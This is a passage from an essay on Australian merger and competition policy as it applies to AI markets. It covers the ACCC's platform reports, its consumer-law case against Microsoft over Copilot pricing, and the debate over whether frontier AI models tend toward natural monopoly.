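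The Australian Financial Review's editorial, *Competition case for merger shake-up is unconvincing*, complained of red tape but welcomed the government's rejection of the ACCC's proposal to make companies prove that their deals were harmless.

Rising markups are a reason to worry about competition, but they don't show that mergers caused the rise. A firm's markup can also rise because it cut its costs or because rivals failed. The case for compulsory merger notification is stronger than the case for a stricter test, because a regulator can't judge a deal it doesn't know about.

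Acquisitions of start-ups are the hardest cases. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), an American research group, told the Australian government that most mergers help competition and that regulators should block them only on concrete evidence of likely harm. Suppose a start-up has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a rival that would save consumers A$1 billion, while selling it to the dominant firm would certainly save A$40 million in costs. Blocking the sale is better on average, because the expected loss of A$100 million exceeds the saving. A rule that requires likely harm would still allow the sale, because the chance of harm is only 10 per cent.

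But the 10 per cent is a guess. If the true chance is 2 per cent, the expected loss is only A$20 million and the regulator has blocked a good merger. ICLE is right that uncertainty alone is a poor reason to stop a merger, but the regulator should still give some weight to a low probability of a very large harm.

### What the ACCC has said about AI

Most of what the ACCC has said about competition in AI concerns harm that might happen. In its 2023 report on how large platforms expand into new products, it warned that they could use data, default settings and bundles to extend their power into newer markets. Its final platform report in 2025 covered cloud computing and generative AI. Some companies rent out computing power, build AI models and own the software people use to reach them, so they could favour their own models or make it expensive for customers to leave. The ACCC recommended continued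 monitoring. The harmful conduct it said it had observed was mostly in older markets, such as search and app stores.

Leigh had raised similar concerns in a September 2023 speech, where he listed five risks to competition, including scarce chips and private data (Australian Treasury, 2023). He put Nvidia's share of generative AI chips above 70 per cent. He also thought AI could help small firms grow faster and put pressure on lazy incumbents.

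The ACCC has brought one case involving an AI product, suing Microsoft under consumer law in October 2025. It alleged that Microsoft led about 2.7 million subscribers to believe they had to accept its Copilot assistant at a higher price or cancel, and didn't properly tell them about a cheaper plan without Copilot. The annual price of a personal subscription had risen from A$109 to A$159. Because the allegation is that Microsoft misled people, the case doesn't depend on whether the company has market power.

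In comments to regulators on generative AI, ICLE argued that too much enforcement could cause the harms that policymakers want to prevent. If large technology companies fear an investigation whenever they invest in an AI start-up or launch a model, the market may end up with fewer serious competitors. This is a reasonable objection to a ban on partnerships, but a weaker one to rules that make it easier for customers to switch.

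The digital competition regime was still a proposal in late 2026. Treasury began consulting on it in December 2024 and suggested starting with app stores and advertising technology. Under that plan, AI models would be covered only if the government later decided to include them.

### Does AI tend towards monopoly?

Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than several. A leading model costs a great deal to train but much less to offer to one more customer. Suppose training costs $1 billion and serving each customer costs $20. One firm with 100 million customers has an average cost of $30 per customer. If two firms each train a model and split those customers equally, the average rises to $40 because the second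 model adds $1 billion to the total cost.

*AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), an essay in the *Minnesota Law Review*, lists antimonopoly legal scholars, think tanks and mainstream economists among those who warn of monopoly in AI. It argues that followers can catch up cheaply. In its example, a follower that can build a nearly equal model for $100 million has an average cost of only $22 per customer if it has 50 million customers. The leader then can't charge much more than that unless customers will pay extra for a slightly better model.

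Recent evidence about the models themselves supports the essay. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model with freely downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. He used benchmark scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, and such scores may miss differences that matter to paying customers. Still, a three-month lead leaves little time to earn back the cost of training.

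If followers can cheaply copy most of an advance within months, fewer companies may be willing to pay for the next one, possibly leaving only those that can fund research from their other businesses. Competition between AI models also does little to reduce concentration in chips or cloud computing, where followers need factories or data centres to catch up.

Holden's theory of dominance may fit AI less well than social media. A chatbot doesn't become much more useful to one person because her friends use it too. If the network effect α is small, last year's popularity doesn't determine this year's winner, and a better or cheaper model can gain customers gradually. High training costs alone don't make α larger, but shared tools or data from users could.

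Holden hasn't applied his 2020 reasoning to AI, so what follows is inference. He would probably ask first what the market failure is, and a small number of firms wouldn't be a sufficient answer. He would want to know whether customers pay more or get worse models than they would with more competition, and whether the cause lies in the models, the chips or the cloud. Then he would ask what value the remedy would destroy. Stopping large companies from investing in AI labs could cut those labs off from the money and computing power they need to compete. Forcing a developer to share its newest model could remove the reason to train it. Limiting the fees that cloud companies charge departing customers would put much less value at risk, and it would help even if nobody could predict which AI company would win.
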